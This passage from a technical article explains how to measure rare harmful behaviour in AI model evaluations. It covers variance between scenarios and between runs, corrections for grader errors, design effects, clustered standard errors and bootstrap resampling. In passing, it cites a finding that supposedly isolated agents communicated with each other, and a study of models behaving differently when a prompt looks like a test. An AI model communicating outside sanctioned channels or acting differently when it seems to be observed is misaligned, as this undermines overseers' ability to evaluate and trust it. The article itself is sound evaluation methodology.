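Model B illustrates the difference between the two questions. Running more conversations in the same 40 scenarios would measure its event rate on them to any desired precision, but would not show how many other scenarios resemble the one that produced five events. Suppose exactly one in 40 scenarios in the population is like that one. A fresh sample of 40 would have a 36% chance of including no such scenarios and a 26% chance of including two or more. Each one adds about 1.25 percentage points to the measured rate, so chance in selecting scenarios could make the model look nearly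 harmless or twice as bad.

Milletarì and Kundu express this as a formula. With M scenarios drawn at random from the population and N runs of each,

variance of the overall average = (variance between scenarios + average variance within scenarios ÷ N) ÷ M

The variance between scenarios measures how much their true event rates differ. Adding scenarios reduces its contribution to the error in the average, but adding runs of the same scenarios does not. If the target is the average over the fixed set of scenarios, this term drops out of the formula. The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from the population of interest, and Milletarì and Kundu note that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

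Evaluators therefore need to say which population they mean. For scenarios that a model has written, the obvious population is everything the same model would write from the same instructions, which may not resemble what users do. Gupta and colleagues had several models write 100 political scenarios each and found that the scenarios' slant depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5's scenarios were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more often toward the Democrats. Evaluators can decide what to treat as a sample by asking which parts of the evaluation another team could reasonably have replaced. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and the wording of prompts as samples from a wider population. It treats the model and its temperature (which controls how random the output is) as fixed, because people usually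 choose those on purpose.

To estimate performance across the population, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. For harmful events, a simple version is

log(p_i ÷ (1 − p_i)) = a + u_i

Here p_i is the event rate in scenario i, a is the level for a typical scenario and u_i is how much scenario i differs from that level. In the usual version of the model, the values of u_i follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Fitting the model separates real differences between scenarios from variation between runs of the same scenario, and pulls extreme estimates for small groups toward the average.

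Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three sets of test questions. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower. The analysis also revealed differences that averages hide. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two kinds of reasoning problem. On word problems about tables, the models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the models had to judge whether an argument was valid, their scores varied less between questions and more between repeated attempts at the same question. Evaluators of harm could use the same breakdown to decide whether they need more scenarios or more runs.

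These models are harder to trust when events are rare. Model B has 38 scenarios with no events and one with five, which is very little data for estimating how scenarios differ, and a bell curve may be the wrong shape for those differences if most scenarios are safe and a few are dangerous. The results are also easy to misread. If a is −6 and the standard deviation of the u_i is 2, a typical scenario has an event rate of 0.25%, but the average over all scenarios is 1.4% because a few have much higher rates. Reporting the typical rate as the overall rate would understate the harm almost sixfold. Kahan and colleagues (2022) also warn that mixed models do not weight all trials or all groups equally, so their estimates can be biased when the effect being measured depends on group size.

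### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader catches every real event and flags nothing else. When a harm is rare, even a good grader can raise so many false flags that the raw rate is useless. Suppose that a model causes harm in 0.1% of conversations, and that the grader catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

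False alarms can outnumber real events because harmless conversations are much more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026), a study of Pinterest, calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless items makes about half of all flags false. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of citations were made up, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged as made up would be real citations.

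If the grader's error rates are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless trials that it flags. In the example, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

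The difficulty is that the top of the fraction is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the evaluators believed that the false-positive rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the truth. If they believed it was 1.1%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. To estimate the false-positive rate, they have to compare the grader's verdicts with people's on a sample of conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from that sample in the variance of the corrected rate:

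variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

In this formula, q is the flagged rate among n trials, r is the corrected rate, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ harmless conversations, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. If people have labeled 1,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the rate itself. About 99% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, so running more than 100,000 trials would hardly help. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take roughly 50,000 labeled harmless conversations, as well as more trials.

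*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a set of films from only three examples, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. This avoids an impossible figure, but a zero then means only that the grader flagged no more cases than its errors alone would produce.

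Comparing models adds another risk, because a grader may make more mistakes with one model's answers than with another's. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 0.1%, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations with the first and 1.5% with the second. If evaluators use the 1% figure for both, the second model's corrected rate will be 0.66%, and it will seem more than six times as dangerous as the first. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case with biology questions, where a shared correction made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model before relying on a shared correction.

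### Reading every flagged conversation

When events are rare, a simpler remedy is often to have people read every conversation the grader flags. In an evaluation of 400 conversations with 6 real events, a grader with the error rates above would flag about 9. Even reading the 1,089 flagged conversations out of 100,000 would take about 90 hours at five minutes each, far less than labeling 50,000 harmless conversations. The readers should apply the written definition of an event and, where possible, not know which model they are judging.

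If the readers are right, reading removes the false alarms. That leaves 90 confirmed events in 100,000 conversations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated rate of 0.1%. An error in the sensitivity now changes the estimate much less than an error in the false-positive rate did before. If the true sensitivity were between 80% and 95%, the estimate would stay between 0.09% and 0.11%.

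But the readers see only what the grader flagged, and a grader can miss nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The chatbot's automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated a fixed rule. A judge model often described problems in its notes, but the check did not use them. No conversations were flagged, so readers would have had nothing to review. The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails here, because with no flags and a sensitivity of zero it gives zero divided by zero.

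Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find rare events that the grader missed. In the example with 100,000 conversations, the grader misses 10 events among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none of them. Evaluators can instead test the grader on conversations they already know to be harmful, although examples written for the test may be easier to detect than natural ones.

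Evaluators can also concentrate on unflagged conversations that look suspicious, such as those that scored just below the threshold. Dobi and colleagues use a version of this method to select content for labeling, choosing items that seem risky more often than others and giving each item a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. For example, evaluators could read every conversation that scored 5 or 6 and one in a hundred of those that scored lower, counting each event in the second group as 100 events. This gives an unbiased estimate of the number of missed events, but if most of them have very low scores, the estimate will depend on whether one or two turn up in the sample.

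## Correlated conversations and how many to run

Evaluators have to decide how many conversations to run and how to divide them among scenarios. Ten conversations that start from one scenario usually provide less information than ten that each start from a different one, because the scenario affects how likely harm is.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always causes harm in 2.5% of scenarios and never does in the rest. The first conversation in a scenario then shows whether the model causes harm there, and repeating the scenario adds no information. Ten conversations in one randomly chosen scenario therefore have a 2.5% chance of finding the harm, while one conversation in each of ten randomly chosen scenarios gives a 22% chance.

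### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Most evaluations fall somewhere between this extreme and complete independence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures where:

ρ = between-scenario variance ÷ (between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance)

The between-scenario variance is the variance of the scenarios' true event rates. The within-scenario variance measures how much outcomes differ among conversations that start from the same scenario. ρ is 0 if every scenario has the same event rate, and 1 if some scenarios always lead to harm and the others never do.

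To see what ρ does to an average, take a group of m conversations whose outcomes each have variance v. If they were independent, the variance of their sum would be mv. But each conversation also has a covariance of ρv with each of the other m − 1, so the variance of the sum is mv + m(m − 1)ρv, or mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of conversations ÷ design effect

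The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people within neighborhoods. A design effect of 1.5 means the average has 1.5 times the variance it would have if the conversations were independent. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the confidence interval is about 22% wider.

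The effective sample size of a single group can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models classify the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The loss is greatest when a model's responses hardly vary. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios and 30 responses per scenario from each model. With the randomness switched off, the 30 responses were nearly identical, and treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

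For rare harms, ρ can be low even when scenarios differ a lot. Suppose half of all scenarios have an event rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 3%. The between-scenario variance is then only 0.015², and ρ is about 0.015. With 10 conversations per scenario, the design effect is 1.14, which hardly matters. With 100 per scenario, it is 2.5. A high ρ for a rare harm means that a few scenarios produce it in a large share of their conversations.

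### Models A and B with scenarios as the unit

Models A and B each had 6 harmful conversations out of 400, and treating the conversations as independent gave both a standard error of 0.61 percentage points. The evaluators can instead treat the scenario as the unit and calculate the standard error from the 40 group means:

standard error = sqrt(sum of (group mean − overall mean)² ÷ (N − 1) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of scenarios. For Model A, six group means are 10% and the rest are 0%, so the sum of squares is 0.051 and the standard error is 0.57 points. For Model B, the scenario with a group mean of 50% accounts for most of the sum of squares, which is 0.251, and the standard error is 1.27 points.

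| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with conversations as the unit | 0.61 points | 0.61 points |
| Standard error with scenarios as the unit | 0.57 points | 1.27 points |
| Design effect (ratio of the squared standard errors) | 0.89 | 4.36 |
| Intraclass correlation | about 0 | 0.373 |
| Effective sample size | about 400 | about 92 |

Model B's 400 conversations are worth about 92 independent ones. Running more in the same scenarios would help very little, since even a thousand conversations from one scenario would be worth fewer than 2.7 independent ones.

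Model A's design effect is slightly below 1 because no scenario had two events. Chance alone would often produce such a spread, so the evaluators should treat Model A's ρ as zero and not claim that its 400 conversations are equivalent to more than 400 independent ones.

Model B's larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty, but it is itself a rough estimate because it depends almost entirely on one scenario. If the evaluators had happened to choose a harmless scenario instead, they would have found one event, a rate of 0.25% and a standard error of 0.25 points, with no sign that they had missed anything.

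### Finding the independent unit

In the example, the independent unit is the scenario, but real evaluations often have several layers. Evaluators can identify the independent unit by asking what they sampled separately and what several conversations shared.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' safety with teenagers, shows the layers clearly. It evaluated 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and a model playing a teenager. Clinicians wrote 106 seed scenarios, and the researchers expanded these into 983 variants in which the teenager behaves differently, for instance by hiding part of the problem, declining help or pushing back when the chatbot refuses something. The researchers tested each chatbot on the variants twice, with and without an instruction saying that the user was a teenager.

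One chatbot under one of these conditions therefore had about 900 conversations, but they came from only 106 seeds, with eight or nine conversations per seed. Conversations from the same seed share a teenager and a problem. Many also share an opening, because the researchers ran a conversation up to a certain point, copied it and continued each copy with a different reply. If a chatbot made a mistake before that point, every copy would contain it.

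Mock and colleagues scored conversations on 22 safety criteria. To avoid counting such mistakes repeatedly, they counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any variant. Without the added instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 59 of 421 such ratings, or 14.0%. These ratings are still not independent, because all 421 come from at most 106 scenarios. The standard error is probably between 1.7 percentage points, which assumes independent ratings, and about 3.4 points, which assumes that all ratings from the same scenario agree.

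GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager in every SAFE-Teen conversation, so the spread of the results can't show how much they would change with a different simulated user. To measure that, evaluators would need to use several simulators and treat the simulator as a unit too. Similarly, ten thousand conversations with one trained model can measure that model's event rate precisely, but they provide only one observation of the training method. A developer who wants to know whether the method reduces harm needs several separate training runs.

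The date of a run can matter as well. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that repeated runs could depend on each other if a company changes how it runs a model or reuses stored results. Agents can also affect one another directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, so their runs were not independent.

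Items with different labels may come from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses 250 templates for math problems that other researchers derived from 100 original questions. Qiu first divided the templates into two sets that were supposed to be separate, one for making predictions and one for checking them. But at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions behind the first set also had templates in the second, at a different difficulty. Qiu then divided the templates by original question instead. Scenarios written by a model can have the same problem if many of them are rewordings of a few ideas.

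### Clustered standard errors

When groups differ in size, or when the data are severity scores, evaluators can use a more general formula. Miller brought it into AI evaluation from the social sciences in 2024. It starts with the simple standard error and adds a term for every pair of trials in the same group, or cluster:

clustered standard error = sqrt(simple standard error² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (score i − average) × (score j − average))

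The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If two trials in a cluster are both above the average or both below it, the product of their differences from the average is positive and the standard error grows, while a pair with one above and one below shrinks it. In Model B's worst scenario, the five harmful conversations form 20 ordered pairs, which each add about 0.97 to the sum and together account for nearly all of the increase. The formula gives 1.25 points for Model B, slightly less than the 1.27 above because it doesn't include a small correction for the number of scenarios.

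Miller applied the formula to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so it gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would. MGSM has 250 math questions, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The effect of clustering varies widely, so evaluators have to measure it. Accounting for it can also show that a test doesn't reliably separate models that appeared to differ. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that a knowledge test could not reliably separate four of the nine neighboring pairs in its top ten, and that this number rose to six when the test's 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

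Anthropic's summary *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluators drew separately. If they drew seed scenarios and wrote nine variants of each, the nine variants of a seed form one cluster. Evaluators can also calculate these standard errors with the bootstrap, by resampling whole clusters. Both methods tend to underestimate the standard errors when there are few clusters.

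### More scenarios or more runs

The same reasoning can guide the design of an evaluation before anyone runs it. Milletarì and Kundu's formula separates the two sources of error in an average over N randomly chosen scenarios with k runs each, namely real differences between scenarios and chance variation within them:

variance of the overall average = between-scenario variance ÷ N + within-scenario variance ÷ (N × k)

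Only more scenarios can shrink the first term, so it is a floor that no number of extra runs can break.

The evaluators can estimate both variances from a first round of results if each scenario has at least two runs. For a scenario with group mean g, the within-scenario variance is g(1 − g) × k/(k − 1), which they average over the scenarios. To get the between-scenario variance, they divide this average by k and subtract the result from the variance of the group means. For Model B, the estimates are 0.0094 within scenarios and 0.0055 between them. For Model A, the between-scenario estimate is slightly below zero, so the evaluators should use zero.

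With Model B's 40 scenarios, the floor is sqrt(0.0055/40), or 1.17 points. The standard error would be 1.93 points with one run per scenario, 1.27 with ten, and 1.18 with a hundred, which would take 4,000 conversations instead of 400. The table shows how much the evaluators could have reduced the standard error by dividing the same 400 conversations differently, if the two variances are right.

| Scenarios | Conversations per scenario | Standard error for Model B |
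|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.61 points |
| 200 | 2 | 0.71 points |
| 100 | 4 | 0.89 points |
| 40 | 10 | 1.27 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1.73 points |

For Model A, whose scenarios seem equally risky, every row would show about 0.61 points. Spreading conversations over more scenarios can make the average much more precise and doesn't make it less precise, so it is the safer choice when new scenarios are free.

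Scenarios are not always free. A clinician may need an hour to write one, while a further conversation costs a few cents. If a scenario costs c_s and a conversation costs c_r, the total cost is N × (c_s + k × c_r). Minimizing the variance for a fixed total gives

best k = sqrt((within-scenario variance ÷ between-scenario variance) × (c_s ÷ c_r))

Suppose a scenario costs $10 and a conversation $0.50. For Model B, the formula gives a best k of about 6. The original design of 40 scenarios with ten conversations each would cost $600. For the same money, the evaluators could run 46 scenarios six times each and get a standard error of 1.24 points instead of 1.27. With three runs each, they could afford 52 scenarios and get 1.29. The exact number of runs matters little between three and ten, but running 57 scenarios only once each would raise the standard error to 1.62.

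If harm were spread more evenly across scenarios, repeats would be more useful. In the earlier case where half the scenarios have a 3% rate and the rest are safe, the best k at these prices is 36. When software writes the scenarios for almost nothing, the formula favors one run per scenario, plus enough repeats to estimate the two variances. Anthropic's behavioral audit, with about two sessions per scenario, is close to this.

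### What repeated runs have bought in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured how much repetition can achieve on a coding test. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. For each model they calculated a ceiling, the largest factor by which endless repetition could reduce the variance of the score compared with a single run:

ceiling = 1 + within-problem variance ÷ between-problem variance

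The median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Pooling all the runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

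Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times at first, mainly to estimate the variances, and then spending the rest of the budget on more problems. On their figures, repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run.

Their ceiling comes from one benchmark with fairly low randomness, and harmful behavior may be different. Model B's ceiling is 2.7, so repetition could narrow its interval by up to 39%. Agents that work over many steps can also vary more from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of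 the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The simple standard error for one run of 500 tasks is 2.1 points, so about half of the variance came from chance in the agent's behavior and half from the choice of tasks.

Voice agents seem to be even less consistent. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 213 scenarios. On accuracy, the median gap between the share of scenarios a system passed at least once and the share it passed every time was 44 points. Repeats can also show where a system is unreliable. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent tried 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16, where further runs would be informative.

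Qiu studied the effect of using too few sources. A model answered 100 math problems in each of four designs, and the number of templates behind those problems differed between designs. Each template produces many versions of a problem by changing details such as the numbers. The table shows how much the score varied over 1,000 repeated samples and how often the usual 95% interval contained the true score.

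| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about equally wide in all four designs, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the reported result. Templates were an extreme case, with a ρ of 0.74, whereas ρ was only about 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. Even so, 40 coding tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

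Qiu recommends estimating ρ before the main evaluation, either from earlier systems' results on the same test or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. Evaluators can then predict the standard error of each possible design and choose one that is precise enough. On the math test, 50 templates with two problems each would keep the standard error to at most 4 points. With only 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard error by about 2%. After the evaluation, evaluators should multiply the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. In the ten-template design, this made the interval 2.8 times as wide and raised coverage to 93%.

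The method worked for average success but not for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which is the counterpart of the "any of k" rate for harm. Coverage for that measure was as low as 76% even after the correction. A small pilot is also likely to miss rare dangerous scenarios. If one scenario in 40 resembles Model B's worst, a pilot of 15 has a 68% chance of including none, and the estimated ρ would then probably be near zero. Evaluators can plan for a higher ρ than the pilot shows or look at earlier models' results on the same scenarios, although ρ differs between models.

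### How many trials it takes to see an event

An evaluation can't say much about a harm that it is unlikely to encounter even once. If each of n independent trials has probability p of containing an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is roughly 3/p. The last column of the table gives a stricter target, a standard error no larger than a quarter of the rate, which requires about 16 expected events.

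| Event rate | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one event | Trials for a standard error of a quarter of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | about 520 |
| 1.5% | 199 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 160,000 |

These numbers are for independent trials. Evaluators who run conversations in groups should multiply the last column by the design effect. If ρ were as high as Model B's, groups of ten would raise the number of conversations from 1,050 to about 4,600. Comparing two models requires a separate calculation.

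Grouping also raises the number of conversations needed to see a first event. Suppose that one scenario in 40 causes harm half of the time and the rest are safe, so the overall rate is 1.25%. With one conversation per scenario, 239 conversations give a 95% chance of at least one event. With ten per scenario, the same chance requires 119 scenarios, or 1,190 conversations, because most of the repeats go to scenarios that never cause harm.

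### Directing extra runs to suspicious scenarios

Evaluators can also run every scenario a few times and then concentrate on those that look dangerous. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this idea on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt five times and, separately, 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% with five runs to 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. So five runs gave a good estimate of the overall rate but were far too few to find all the prompts that could cause harm.

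They then trained a program to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later, using each prompt's wording and meaning and the results of the first five runs on other prompts. Among the tenth it ranked riskiest, 41% produced an unsafe response in the 150 runs, compared with 16% of all the apparently safe prompts. Extra runs on only this tenth would have found about a quarter of the hidden failures, compared with about a tenth if the prompts had been chosen at random. A much simpler method, choosing prompts similar to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well. The automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses, so some of the failures may not be real.

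Pooling these extra runs without weights would inflate the overall rate, just as running 90 more conversations in Model B's worst scenario would. If evaluators choose which scenarios to run more often before seeing any results, for instance based on the scenarios' wording, they can remove the bias by giving every scenario equal weight.

Weighting scenarios equally still gives a biased estimate if the extra runs depend on the first results. Suppose every scenario has an event rate of 1.5%, and only those with an event in the first five runs receive 45 more. About 93% of scenarios have no event in the first five runs, so their group means stay at 0%. In the other 7%, the extra runs lower the group mean from at least 20% to about 3.4% on average. The expected average of all the group means is therefore only 0.25%, one sixth of the true rate. The simplest remedy is to estimate the overall rate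 from the first five runs of every scenario and use the later runs only to study the scenarios that had an event.

Researchers have extended the same idea to single responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside a model to identify unfinished responses that seem to be heading toward a harmful result, and devote more of their sampling to continuing those. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often. One of its methods for estimating the original model's failure rate weights each failure by the response's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A response that the alteration made 50 times as likely counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This gives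 the right rate on average if the altered model can produce every kind of failure that the original can. But if a few failures carry most of the weight, the estimate varies widely from one batch to the next, and a batch of practical size may miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

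## Resampling conversations to measure uncertainty

Standard-error formulas work well for averages, but evaluators may also want to report figures without a simple formula, such as the median severity of flagged conversations or the share of scenarios with any event. The bootstrap, introduced by Bradley Efron in 1979, works for all of these. A computer treats the existing data as if they were the population, draws thousands of new samples from them and recalculates the figure each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. This takes seconds and requires no new conversations. The main decision is whether to draw single conversations or whole groups, because the wrong choice can make the confidence interval far too narrow.

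### Drawing single conversations

Suppose that no conversation affects another, as seems to be true of Model A. The evaluators can then draw single conversations:

1. Make a table with one row per conversation, containing 1 if the conversation had an event and 0 if it did not.
2. Pick a row at random and copy it into a new table, leaving the original in place so that it can come up again. Repeat until the new table, or resample, has as many rows as the original.
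3. Calculate the event rate in the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the rates from lowest to highest. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

Model A's table has 400 rows, six of which contain a 1, so every draw has a 1.5% chance of picking an event. The percentiles fall at 2 and 11 events, which gives an interval from 0.5% to 2.75%. The usual formula gave 0.3% to 2.7%. The bootstrap interval extends further above 1.5% than below it because counts of rare events can't fall below zero but are occasionally high.

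The steps are the same for severity scores. The evaluators put the score in each row and calculate the average, the median or the share of conversations that scored at least 7. But no resample can contain a conversation worse than the worst one observed, so the bootstrap measures uncertainty poorly at the extreme end of the scale.

### Batches that mean nothing

Evaluation software often runs conversations in batches to stay within a provider's limits. Suppose it ran Model A's 400 conversations in random order, in five batches of 80, and the evaluators bootstrapped the five batch means instead of the conversations. The order of the means doesn't affect their average, so there are only C(9, 5) = 126 distinct resamples, no matter how many times the computer draws. Resampling only five values also gives a variance that is, on average, four-fifths of what it should be.

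The interval also depends on how the events happened to fall into batches:

| Events in the five batches | 95% interval from the batch means |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25% to 2% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25% to 2.75% |

If six events fall into five batches at random, the even pattern occurs about 12% of the time and the uneven one about 23%, so neither is unusual. The conversations are the same in both cases, but one interval is more than three times as wide as the other.

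Resampling single conversations removes both problems. The number of possible resamples is extremely large, and the interval is 0.5% to 2.75% no matter how the software grouped the conversations into batches. Evaluators who saved only the batch means can still resample conversations for events, because multiplying each mean by 80 gives the number of events in the batch, but not for severity scores, because many sets of scores have the same mean.

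A batch is arbitrary if moving conversations between batches would have made no difference. If the provider updated the model between two batches, or each batch used a different simulated user, the batches are real groups and the evaluators should account for them.

### Drawing whole scenarios

Scenarios are real groups too. If the evaluators resample Model B's conversations individually, they get the same interval as for Model A, 0.5% to 2.75%, because both tables have six events in 400 rows. This procedure ignores which scenario each conversation came from, so it draws the five events in Model B's worst scenario separately, as if they were unrelated.

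To preserve the groups, the evaluators change step 2. They draw 40 scenarios with replacement and keep all ten conversations from each. A resample has a (39/40)^40, or 36%, chance of leaving out Model B's worst scenario and a 26% chance of including it at least twice. In 13% of resamples, Model B has no events, compared with 0.2% when the evaluators draw single conversations. The interval for Model B widens to between 0% and 4.25%, while Model A's stays at 0.5% to 2.75%.

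The general rule is to resample the unit that the evaluators drew independently, which varies between studies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, resamples whole transcripts rather than individual messages. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of when agents decide to use tools for harmful requests, resamples behaviors and keeps every record for each one. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models protect people from AI-written scams, uses 20 families of scenarios. Each resample draws 20 families and keeps all their variants. *Beyond Detection* cautions that the resulting intervals describe variation across the families its researchers constructed and do not guarantee anything about real use.

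Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, compared four models' research proposals on 200 sets of scientific papers. Each set gave six pairwise comparisons, for a total of 1,200. Resampling the sets instead of the individual comparisons made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples either way.

If a scenario is drawn twice in a resample, any later calculation that uses scenario labels must treat the copies as two scenarios. If the copies kept the same label, the software would merge them into one large group. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, therefore gave each copy a new label.

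### Keeping the scenarios fixed

Evaluators should resample scenarios to estimate the event rate across a wider population of scenarios. If they care only about these 40, they should keep all 40 and draw ten conversations with replacement within each one. The interval is then 0.5% to 2.75% for Model A and 0.75% to 2.5% for Model B. Model B's interval is narrower because its worst scenario is in every resample and contributes about five events each time.

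The same data can therefore give Model B an upper limit of 2.5% or 4.25%, depending on the question, so a report should state what its authors resampled. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes Anthropic for labeling some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without explaining exactly what the bars show. The bars could be standard errors or confidence intervals at any confidence level. If the phrase means that Anthropic resampled only the runs within each problem, the bars describe that fixed set of problems and would be too narrow for new ones.

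Zhou and colleagues simulated a coding test with 99 problems and computed intervals by resampling only the runs within each problem. These intervals contained the average for new problems 11% to 46% of the time, and the average for the 99 problems 86% to 91% of the time. The second range is still below 95% because resampling only five runs gives too little variation, as does resampling five batches.

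### Cluster, hierarchical and single-draw bootstraps

There are three common ways to resample data in which each scenario has several conversations. The cluster bootstrap draws whole scenarios and keeps every conversation in each, as described above. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws scenarios, but then draws conversations with replacement within each one, with a fresh draw each time a scenario is repeated. The single-draw bootstrap keeps only one randomly chosen conversation from each scenario it draws, so a resample of Model A or B has 40 conversations instead of 400.

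| Method | Interval for Model A | Interval for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations, ignoring scenarios | 0.5% to 2.75% | 0.5% to 2.75% |
| Cluster | 0.5% to 2.75% | 0% to 4.25% |
| Hierarchical | 0.25% to 3.25% | 0% to 4.75% |
| Single-draw | 0% to 5% | 0% to 5% |

The single-draw method gives both models the same interval because one conversation from a randomly chosen scenario has a 1.5% chance of containing an event, whether or not the events are concentrated. That interval reflects the uncertainty of an evaluation with one conversation per scenario, so it is too wide for this estimate, which uses ten.

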